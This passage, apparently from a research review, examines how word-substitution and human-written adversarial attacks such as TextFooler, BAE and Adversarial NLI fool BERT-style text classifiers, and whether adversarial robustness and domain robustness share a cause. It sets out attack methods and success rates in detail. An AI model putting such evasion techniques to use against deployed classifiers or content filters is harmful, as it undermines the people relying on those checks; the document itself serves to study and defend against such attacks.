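| Fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

Accuracy after the attack was highest on fake news because TextFooler could easily make the classifier label real articles as fake, but the reverse was much harder.

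Other teams got similar results on IMDb. Jin and colleagues' figures imply an attack success rate of 85.0% against BERT, the same rate Yoo and Qi later found. In *SAFER* (2020), TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

Much of the drop in accuracy comes from how the attack ranks words to decide which to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT scored 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%. The program still chose each replacement by its effect on the model, so careless rewording by a person would probably reduce accuracy less.

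*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) gives a reason BERT can do well on ordinary text and still be easy to attack. Harmful word swaps lie close to almost every input, but they are a tiny share of all possible swaps, so ordinary writing seldom contains one.

Many of the harmful edits also work on only one model. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDb reviews that had fooled the CNN, it labelled 90.2% of them correctly, almost as many as without an attack. For the reviews that had fooled the LSTM, the figure was 87.9%. Edits carried over more often in natural language inference. On SNLI, the examples that had fooled BERT reduced two LSTM-based models, InferSent and ESIM, to 58.2% and 54.6% accuracy. An attacker who cannot query the target classifier therefore has a much weaker attack on long reviews.

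The accuracy figures assume that the edits don't change the correct label. Jin and colleagues had two people label a mixture of original and altered texts, and the labels for the two versions matched for 92% of MR examples and 85% of SNLI examples. Some of the mismatches were real changes of meaning. For example, if the premise is "a kid with red hat is running", changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. If 8% of the successful attacks on BERT in MR were invalid, discarding them would raise its accuracy under attack by about six points, from 11.5% to 17.5%, which is still far below its accuracy on the original texts.

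A second check was less favourable to TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, asked three people to judge the sentiment of original and altered reviews from three datasets. The judges were 90% to 96% accurate on the originals and 79% to 83% accurate on TextFooler's versions. TextFooler changed one review from "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", which is still clearly positive but unnatural.

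Jin and colleagues also trained BERT on examples that had fooled it. Its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack had to change more words to succeed, but it still succeeded on most texts.

### How much pretraining helped

After TextFooler's attack, BERT was between 3 and 13 points more accurate than the LSTM on the five classification datasets, but it had almost no advantage in natural language inference. On SNLI, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, while InferSent fell to 3.5% and ESIM to 5.1%. On the matched part of MultiNLI, BERT's lead over ESIM shrank from 7.5 points to 1.9, and its accuracy fell to 9.6%.

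Later attacks have similar results on film reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, hides a word and uses BERT to predict others that fit the context, as in BERT's pretraining. A sentence encoder then filters out words that change the meaning, since "bad" fits "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. The strongest version also inserts a new word next to each replacement.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used a genetic algorithm called GAversary. It keeps a population of altered versions of a text, combines the more damaging ones, adds further replacements at random positions, and repeats. They ran it alongside Yoo and Qi's A2T attack.

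The next table shows accuracy on MR after each attack. The first row comes from Jin and colleagues, the next two from Garg and Ramakrishnan, and the last two from Singh and colleagues. Before the attacks, BERT scored 84% to 86% in the three studies, and the older models scored 77% to 81%.

| Attack | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 2019 run | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, 2020 run | 21.2 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
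| BAE, replacing and inserting | 7.9 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| A2T | 44.3 | 38.6 | 59.8 |
| GAversary | 5.8 | 7.0 | 19.5 |

BERT leads the better of the two older models by 5 to 15 points in every row, more than it did before the attack. The choice of attack matters more than the choice of model. BERT's score ranges from 11.5% to 59.8% across attacks, and even two runs of TextFooler produced results 19 points apart, probably because Garg and Ramakrishnan limited how much an edit could change a sentence's meaning. GAversary is more effective than A2T because it alters more of the text, about 21% of the words compared with 12%, and some of its edits are poor English, such as "per screen" for "the screen".

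Pretraining did not always make classifiers more robust to attack. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on seven datasets, BERT was less accurate under attack than the CNN and the LSTM on three of them, although it had been the most accurate model on those three before the attack. On Amazon reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 30%, while the CNN's fell from 82% to 42% and the LSTM's from 88% to 31%. The other two datasets were Yelp and MPQA, a dataset of positive and negative opinions.

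Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's size and pretraining explain the cases where it does better. Its architecture may also matter. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, found that models built on self-attention, the defining mechanism of transformers, were more robust to adversarial edits than recurrent models such as LSTMs. BERT differs from the GloVe models in size, architecture and pretraining, so comparing them cannot show which of the three helped.

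Pretraining therefore helps under attack as well as under natural shifts. BERT's 13-point lead over the LSTM on attacked IMDb reviews is larger than its lead of about 8 points in the 2020 comparison, when models trained on IMDb were tested on SST-2. But BERT labelled 87.6% of the SST-2 sentences correctly and only 13.6% of the attacked reviews, which is too few for a company to use it as a filter.

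Fine-tuned BERT classifiers are still the usual targets in this research, and the attacks from 2019 and 2020 remain standard tests. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial text, uses TextFooler and BAE among its four attacks. It focuses on word substitution, arguing that spell-checkers catch most typo-based attacks and that attacks that rewrite whole sentences seldom succeed.

### AdvGLUE: one test set from fourteen attacks

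An attack normally produces different edited texts for each model. To compare models on the same texts, *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fixed test set, AdvGLUE, which covers five tasks from GLUE. Earlier comparisons also used two of these, SST-2 for sentiment and MultiNLI for inference. The other three are RTE, a smaller inference dataset; QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question; and QQP, in which it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

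Wang and colleagues used 14 attack methods. Five change individual words, including TextFooler and TextBugger, which introduces typing errors such as "bybble" for "bubble". Another five work on whole sentences. Three rephrase the sentence, and two add distracting material, such as a random web link or the phrase "and true is true". The remaining four supply examples that people wrote or generated from hand-made templates, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying".

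For the word-level and rephrasing attacks, Wang and colleagues generated examples against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept only those that all three misclassified. They also dropped word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed, and kept only the rephrased sentences closest in meaning to their originals. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four gave it its original label.

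Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to AdvGLUE's distracting and human-written examples, because they considered those examples valid already. They make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples (35%), so only about two-thirds of the test set had to fool three models and satisfy five annotators.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested it on both versions of the five tasks. The table shows average scores for the ordinarily trained models.

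| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

A developer could not have predicted from GLUE scores alone how differently these models perform on AdvGLUE. Apart from BERT, they score within three points of one another on GLUE. On AdvGLUE, the same five models are spread over 19 points, and ELECTRA, the best on GLUE, comes last among them. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT and RoBERTa, is half a point behind ELECTRA on GLUE but 19 points ahead on AdvGLUE.

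Even the better AdvGLUE scores are poor. In the SST-2 portion, 830 of the 1,420 sentences are positive, so a program that labelled every sentence positive would score 58.5%. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa scored between 57.9% and 58.6%. BERT scored 33.0%, well below guessing, partly because most of the examples were included only if a BERT model misclassified them. ELECTRA was not used to choose the examples, yet on average it scored lower than RoBERTa, which was. This suggests that several models share the same weaknesses.

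Scores varied widely by type of attack. DeBERTa scored 74.9% on typing errors and 65.1% on TextFooler's substitutions, but 47.2% on distracting additions and 22.8% on the examples from Adversarial NLI (ANLI). BERT's corresponding scores were 32.0%, 42.0%, 24.2% and 13.5%. Models generally did worst on the human-written examples. Wang and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which changed the average score by no more than about four points.

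### How many of the generated examples were invalid

In AdvGLUE, about 90% of successful automatic attacks failed at least one of the filters. The paper's headline finding is that these examples were invalid because they changed the meaning of the text or misled people as well as models, but most failed for other reasons. The next table breaks the figure down for the word-level attacks, as percentages of successful attacks averaged over the five methods.

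| Task | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples, though Wang and colleagues summarize the share as around 60% to 80%. Label problems account for only 10% to 14% of all examples.

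The largest filter dropped edits that fooled, for example, BERT but not RoBERTa, because Wang and colleagues wanted to test weaknesses that several models share. Such edits can still be valid. If the label remains clear to people, BERT has made an error even if RoBERTa has not. TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after filtering, but the 9.0% is not the true rate at which it can fool a model with valid edits.

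The label problem is still serious. Annotators saw only the examples that passed both automatic filters, and they rejected between 53% (SST-2) and 71% (MultiNLI) of them, depending on the task. Nobody checked the labels of the examples the filters removed. Those with too many changed words may well have been invalid more often, while those that fooled only one model may have been invalid more or less often. The share of all generated examples that were invalid is therefore unknown, and it could be well above 14%.

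The annotators' verdicts also depended on the attack method, and typing errors caused the least trouble. In SST-2, annotators disagreed about or relabelled 2.8% of TextBugger's successful examples, compared with 16.0% of TextFooler's. Readers can recover the original word from a typing error, whereas a wrong synonym may change the sentence's meaning. But a spell-checker could undo many of TextBugger's edits, so the attacks that best preserve the label may also be the easiest to defend against.

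### Examples that people write to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues used people instead of a search program to write the attacks. They gave crowd workers a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. After each attempt, workers saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a hypothesis fooled the model, two other people checked its label, and a third settled any disagreement.

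Each of the three rounds used a stronger model than the last. The first round used BERT Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second used a group of RoBERTa models trained on the same data plus the first round's examples and FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence. The third used another group of RoBERTa models, with the second round's examples added to the training data. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, speeches and how-to articles. The workers' examples went into the training data whether or not they had fooled the model, but the test sets contain only examples confirmed to have fooled it.

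The models became harder to fool. In the first round, workers produced a confirmed error in 18.3% of their examples, after an average of 3.4 tries per passage. In the second and third rounds, the rate fell to between 8% and 9%, after an average of 6.4 tries. The workers had no training in the field, but they could still mislead the best models of the time.

The table shows percentage accuracy on each round's test set. Guessing would score 33%. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the training examples from all three rounds. XLNet is another pretrained transformer from the same period.

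| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored zero on the first test set because that set contains only examples it got wrong. Its scores on the other two rounds are more informative because workers wrote those examples against RoBERTa. BERT still scored below chance on them, although it labelled 91.3% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly. Like the AdvGLUE results for ELECTRA, this suggests that models share weaknesses.

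Training on the workers' examples raised the scores, most of all in the first round. In the later rounds, the models may have learned little about the task. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa that received only the hypothesis, without the passage. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, within three points of the full model. Scores on the third round remain modest for some recent models too. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) measured scores of 45 to 67 out of 100 for prompted open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

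Models make different kinds of errors on Adversarial NLI than on TextFooler's examples. One passage describes a Mexican journalist's career "prior to his assassination", and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste to" him. The correct label is entailment, but the model answered neutral, perhaps because it did not connect the idiom with killing. Nie and colleagues had an expert classify 500 examples from each round. On average, 58% required reasoning from outside knowledge or additional facts, and 27% involved numbers or quantities.

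TextFooler starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly and changes the wording while trying to keep the meaning. If the edit does keep the meaning, any error comes from the wording alone. The hypothesis about the journalist has no easier original, so a model that gets it wrong may lack the knowledge or skill to solve it. Such a model would make the same mistake on ordinary text that requires the same inference.

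## The view that both kinds of robustness have one source

A classifier that gives the same answer when its input changes slightly should also handle new kinds of text, provided that each new text differs only slightly from a familiar one. Yi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which is the most exact argument for treating the two kinds of robustness as one. Its weak point for text is the assumption that the differences are small. A looser argument, which does not rely on distance, traces both kinds of failure to shortcuts in the training data.

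### From small perturbations to new data

Let $\ell(x)$ be a model's loss on an input $x$, a list of numbers such as the word vectors of a text. Yi and colleagues call a model input-robust if its loss changes little, on average, when each input moves by up to $r$ in the direction that changes the loss most:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} |\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)|\Big] \le \epsilon.$$

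Here $P$ is the source of the training data, and the size of a move $\delta$ is the largest change it makes to any single number in the input.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far a new source lies from the training source. It is based on pairing every text from one source with a text from the other so that partners are as close together as possible. In the strictest version, two sources are within distance $r$ if some pairing leaves no partners more than $r$ apart.

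Every text from such a source is then a familiar text plus a perturbation no larger than $r$. If the model's loss barely changes under perturbations of that size, its loss on the new text must be close to its loss on the familiar partner. Yi and colleagues prove that the worst new source within distance $r$ is exactly as damaging as the worst perturbation of every training input:

$$\max_{Q:\, W(P,Q) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(x+\delta)\Big].$$

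The two sides match because an adversary who changes every input in the most harmful way also creates the worst new source of text. The proof assumes that the rule connecting texts to labels stays the same.

A model that withstands the worst perturbations must do well on every nearby source, including ordinary text, but a model that does well on one nearby source may still fail under attack, because that source need not be the worst one. BERT's good results on new domains and its collapse under TextFooler are therefore compatible with the theorem. A classifier that resisted perturbations but did badly on new text close to its training data would be hard to reconcile with it.

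### What the guarantee costs

A real model learns from a limited number of examples, and the full theorem includes a charge for this. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $M$, that each input has $d$ numbers, and that any two inputs differ by at most $D$, adding up the differences over all their numbers. Suppose also that the model is input-robust at radius $2r$ on its $n$ training examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\theta$, its loss on any source within distance $r$ differs from its training loss by at most

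$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

The proof divides the space of possible inputs into cells no wider than $r$. A text from the new source starts in some cell and moves by at most $r$, so it is then within $2r$ of any training example in that cell. The argument works only if the training examples are spread over the cells in roughly the right proportions. This takes far more examples than there are cells, and the number of cells is the large power in the formula.

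BERT Base has 768 numbers in each word vector. Suppose $M = 1$ and $D = r^2$. This is generous because, for any $r$ up to 1, it places every possible text within one permitted perturbation of every other. The exponent is then 3, and there are about 3.6 billion cells. The square-root term falls below 0.1 only with about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ training examples. With IMDb's 25,000 training reviews, the term is about 317, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

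Less generous assumptions make the required number of examples impractically large. A text of 128 word pieces is represented by 98,304 numbers, for which the same calculation gives about $5 \times 10^{17}$ examples. For a single word vector with $r = 0.001$ and $D = 1$, the number has more than six million digits.

The cell count is a crude upper limit, so these figures do not show that input-robust classifiers fail on new text. Yi and colleagues draw mainly qualitative conclusions from the formula. They conclude that more input-robustness and more training data should both help, and that the bound does not depend on model size. But with any realistic amount of data, the theorem guarantees nothing about a text classifier, so the case for a single source depends on the experiments and on whether new text lies close to old text.

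### Whether new text lies near familiar text

Turning film reviews into restaurant reviews would mean changing most of the words in most texts, so the move from one to the other is not a small perturbation of each text. Replacing one word turns "The acting was wonderful" into "The pasta was wonderful", but real reviews seldom match this closely.

Even two sources of film reviews are far apart by this measure. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used IMDb reviews that averaged 239 words and snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, the source of SST, that averaged 20. Pairing an average review with an average snippet means deleting about 200 words.

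Yi and colleagues concede that their bounds become uninformative when the new data are far from the training data. Their example is an image set that includes cartoons of objects the model has seen only in photographs, so most of the pixels change. A new topic likewise changes most of the words in a text, so the same limit seems to apply to their own sentiment experiments, which move between SST-2 and IMDb.

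The argument still fails if $r$ is large enough to reach the new source. A radius wide enough to turn a film review into a restaurant review is also wide enough to turn a positive review into a negative one. Miyato and colleagues found that, after ordinary training on IMDb, "bad" was among the ten words whose vectors were closest to that of "good". A model that kept its output steady over such a radius would have to give positive and negative reviews nearly the same output. Yi and colleagues note that once the radius covers all the data, an input-robust model gives almost the same output everywhere.

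The theorem requires a single space in which both a change of domain and an attacker's edits are small, and no one has shown that text has one. In the vectors of a classifier's last layer, for example, praise for a film and praise for a meal may be close together. But TextFooler's successful edits are large moves in that space, since they move a text across the boundary between labels.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) separates the two problems on similar grounds. It explains that an attack that moves each input by a limited amount always stays within a small Wasserstein distance of the training data, whereas other changes of source can be arbitrarily far away and need different assumptions.

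Distance is still informative about ordinary shifts. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared several measures of distance between datasets, including Wasserstein distance, with the performance that models lost. It found the measures reliable where the datasets really formed separate domains, which was clearer for sentiment analysis than for part-of-speech tagging. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) measured Wasserstein distances between nine kinds of human writing, using features such as text length. Three of the four kinds furthest from the rest also brought the largest drops in detection accuracy. These results support the idea that more distant text is harder to classify, but they are not evidence that resistance to small perturbations helps a classifier handle it.

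### Perturbed vectors and edited words

Yi and colleagues perturbed the word vectors of a text, whereas an attacker can change only its words. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced this kind of training for text, pointed out that a perturbed vector does not correspond to any word and that an adversary presumably cannot access the vectors. They proposed the method to improve ordinary accuracy, and a variant of it cut their model's error on IMDb from 7.39% to 5.91%.

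A word substitution replaces one word's vector with another's, and the two can be far apart. TextFooler accepts synonyms with a cosine similarity as low as 0.7, and two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are 0.77 apart. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argued that a ball around a word's vector is a poor model of such changes because it either leaves out real substitutes or includes a lot of empty space. They trained on the region spanned by the vectors of a word's actual substitutes. Under a genetic-algorithm attack on IMDb reviews, an LSTM scored 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% after training on balls and 79.0% after training on these regions.

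Part of that advantage came from knowing which words the attacker would use. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested defences for BERT on news topics without giving them the attacker's list of synonyms. Under TextFooler, Dong and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 28.2% without the list and 39.0% with it. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%.

Li and colleagues also found that larger perturbations work better. In a common form of adversarial training, raising the size limit from 0.01 to 0.1 increased accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 21.8% to 43.6%. Their own version, which removed the limit and searched for longer, reached 51.5%, and accuracy on unaltered text rose from 94.5% to 95.1%. Perturbing vectors can therefore make a classifier harder to attack with real words, but perturbations at the small end of the usual range hardly reach a word's synonyms,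 let alone the vocabulary of another subject.

### The experiments on new text

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base in three ways and tested it on three of the groups of datasets from the 2020 comparison. One version had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two had adversarial training on word vectors. Of those two, one limited the total length of the perturbation and the other limited the change to each number in the vectors. All scores are for the new source. The first four rows of the table show accuracy in per cent, and the last four show correlation with people's similarity scores, multiplied by 100.

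| Training source → new source | Ordinary | Adversarial, total length limited | Adversarial, each number limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Telephone → letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Telephone → face-to-face speech | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Image captions → video captions | 89.5 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Video captions → image captions | 84.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
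| Headlines → news sentences | 62.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| News sentences → headlines | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by one to two points in all four classification shifts. The MultiNLI rows are the best evidence, because accuracy on telephone conversations hardly changed (83.0% with ordinary training, 83.2% and 82.9% with adversarial training). A general improvement therefore can't explain the gains on letters and face-to-face speech.

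The gains are small compared with the variation between studies. Hendrycks and colleagues' BERT Base, with ordinary fine-tuning, scored 87.5% when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, 2.6 points below Yi and colleagues' ordinary model. When trained on headlines and tested on news sentences, it scored 69.9%, higher than any score in that row. The setups were not identical, and Yi and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs.

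They also count a smaller generalization gap as support, which is misleading in some rows. Under the limit on each number, the gap from video captions to image captions shrank from 14.4 points to 13.5, but this was because the score on the new source fell by a point and the in-domain score fell further.

When the premise holds, as in some image experiments, adversarial training can also improve accuracy on new kinds of input. Yi and colleagues trained a network on small photographs and tested it on copies corrupted by noise, blur, fog and other changes. Average accuracy was 57.8% with ordinary training and 73.8% with adversarial training. For one kind of random noise, which slightly perturbs each pixel, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 80.2%. For fog it fell from 67.0% to 41.0%. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog, like low contrast, shrinks the pixel values and so makes the same perturbation relatively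 larger.

Adversarial training gave almost no benefit on images that differ in background and style. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested four such collections and found an average accuracy of 71.1% with ordinary training and 71.2% with adversarial training. They describe the Wasserstein framework as less practical for real shifts, which are diverse and usually much larger than the perturbations in training. A change of topic in text is more like a change of background than like added noise, and gains of one or two points are consistent with that.

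None of the language experiments included a word-substitution attack, so they do not show one model improving on both measures. Yoo and Qi's tests, which trained classifiers on actual word swaps, come closer to showing this.

### Whether ordinary pretraining already supplies the robustness

Yi and colleagues also used input-robustness to explain why pretrained models do well on new text. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from damaged text, which may teach it to tolerate some damage. To test this, they changed each number in the input word vectors by up to 0.001 and measured how far the last layer's vectors moved in BERT, RoBERTa and a network of the same design with random parameters. They used texts from two GLUE tasks, judging paraphrases and judging grammar. The vectors moved most in the random network and least in RoBERTa.

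This order matches the order of the models on new domains, but a random network is a weak baseline. The experiment did not include the LSTMs that BERT beat in 2020, which had word vectors pretrained on billions of words. RoBERTa differs from BERT in several ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of any one difference. The last layer can also move without the label changing, and BERT's greater stability did not protect it from TextFooler.

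Pretrained models also rank differently on the two kinds of robustness, whereas a shared cause would suggest similar rankings. ELECTRA-large had the best average on *GLUE-X*'s new sources, but on AdvGLUE it scored lower than every other large model in Wang and colleagues' comparison except BERT.

The theory for pretraining has a gap like the one for fine-tuning. If a model's loss stays below $\epsilon$ on all sources near its pretraining data, then its loss near the new task's data is at most $\epsilon + 2M \cdot \text{TV}$. Here $M$ is the highest possible loss, and TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with no text in common. Wikipedia articles and film reviews share no texts, so the bound is more than twice the highest possible loss.

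A further step in the argument is that enough ordinary training can, under some conditions, find the most input-robust model, only more slowly than adversarial training. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that this claim fails in a simplified setting. The setting uses a linear transformer, which omits the usual rescaling of the attention weights. Kumano pretrained it on many two-class tasks, then gave it a new task through labelled examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. Each task has the same two bell-shaped clouds of points, rotated at random, and an adversary may move the point to be classified by a limited distance.

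Ordinary pretraining on unlimited tasks and examples gives the lowest possible error on every new task when there is no adversary. Under attack, its error stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible, however much data the model sees, unless all the informative features are equally noisy. Adversarial pretraining closes this gap as the numbers of tasks and examples grow.

A made-up example with two features shows why. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The best classifier for undisturbed data weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. This classifier relies heavily on B, which has a small average but varies little, and it labels 92% of points correctly. An adversary who can move a point by 0.35 can easily flip the sign of B, and accuracy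 falls to 14%. The best weights against this adversary are about 0.67 and 0.20, which give 85% accuracy on undisturbed points and 75% under attack.

Even with unlimited pretraining, the ordinary model in Kumano's setting handles every new task well but remains easy to attack. That setting is very different from a fine-tuned text classifier, because the inputs are continuous, the new tasks belong to the same family as the old ones, and the experiments on real data used images. On one image collection, ordinarily pretrained transformers scored 78.0% on unaltered images and 23.8% under attack, compared with 74.6% and 62.4% after adversarial pretraining. The result does not contradict Yi and colleagues' theorem, which starts from a model that is already robust, but it undermines the hope that more ordinary pretraining will eventually produce such a model.

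### Shortcuts as a common cause

The shortcut argument avoids the problem with distance, since a classifier that relies on a director's name can misjudge new reviews however close they are to its training data. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) attributes failures on new domains and under attack partly to such spurious correlations. It proposes finding the words a classifier relies on most, then comparing datasets and perturbing the words to separate shortcuts from real evidence.

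Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism for images. In their example, most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels in desert, so a network may learn the background. Adversarial training is supposed to help with both problems by teaching the network to ignore unreliable features. They argue that its effect is small because ordinary perturbations affect the background and the animal alike, so the network becomes less sensitive to both. They got better results by applying the same perturbation to all the images from a source, reasoning that a source's background and style recur across its images.

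This view has difficulty with text because attacks often succeed by changing words that are not shortcuts. When TextFooler turned "great" into "tremendous" and "perfect service" into "faultless services", it replaced the best evidence in the review. "Great" indicates praise for a restaurant as much as for a film, so a classifier is right to rely on it, and doing so will usually work well in a new domain. But the classifier has not learned to treat "tremendous" the same way. Similarly, feature B in the invented case is equally informative in every task, but the adversary can still reverse it.

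Sensitivity to synonym swaps could also be called a shortcut, on the grounds that the classifier relies on particular words instead of their meaning. But the hypothesis that shortcuts explain both weaknesses would then be hard to test, because any error under attack would count as evidence of a shortcut. The hypothesis is clearer if a shortcut is defined as a feature whose connection with the label changes from one source of text to another. On that definition, shortcuts explain many failures on new text and some successful attacks, such as those that edit a name, but not the synonym swaps that cause most of BERT's errors under attack.

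Tejas Gokhale and colleagues reported in 2022 that the two kinds of robustness were positively correlated. A common cause would produce that correlation, but so could a change that made classifiers better at their task. A better test would remove known shortcuts from the training data, then measure accuracy separately under synonym attacks and under attacks on the shortcut words. If reliance on shortcuts causes most failures under attack, accuracy should rise under both.

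## The view that the tests themselves mislead

Critics of the tests question an assumption behind the search for a common cause, that the gap between the two kinds of robustness is as large as the tests suggest. TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 85.0% of IMDb reviews, but a stricter version that accepts only very close synonyms succeeded on 13.9%. If BERT starts at about 91% accuracy, its accuracy falls to about 78% under the stricter attack, some ten points below its score on SST-2 sentences in the 2020 comparison. Much of the gap therefore depends on which edits a tester accepts. Tests on new kinds of text can widen it further if the new text is too easy.

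### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested two attacks, TextFooler on BERT and an older genetic-algorithm attack on an LSTM. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved each passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

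In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the original positive and the altered version negative. Many readers would agree with both labels, but the second counts as an error in the standard success rate.

The edits also often produced poor English. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People shown a mix of real and altered film reviews told the two apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

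Morris and colleagues then built the stricter version, TFAdjusted. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, up from 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they ran, and at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. They set both thresholds using human ratings. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit in which the grammar checker finds a new error. The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted on BERT.

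| | IMDb | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

Removing the word-similarity rule raised the success rate on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence rule raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check only to 11.6%.

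In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were more critical of four attacks: TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack (which also takes its replacements from BERT) and PWWS (which takes them from the dictionary database WordNet). Extrapolating from ratings of individual word swaps, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

For each attack, paid workers rated 100 swaps shown within a short stretch of text, on a scale from 1 to 7. Workers gave an average above 5, "somewhat agree", to 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words, then

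$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack about 6% and a three-word attack about 1.4%. Most attacks change several words, so the estimate for TextFooler is about 4%.

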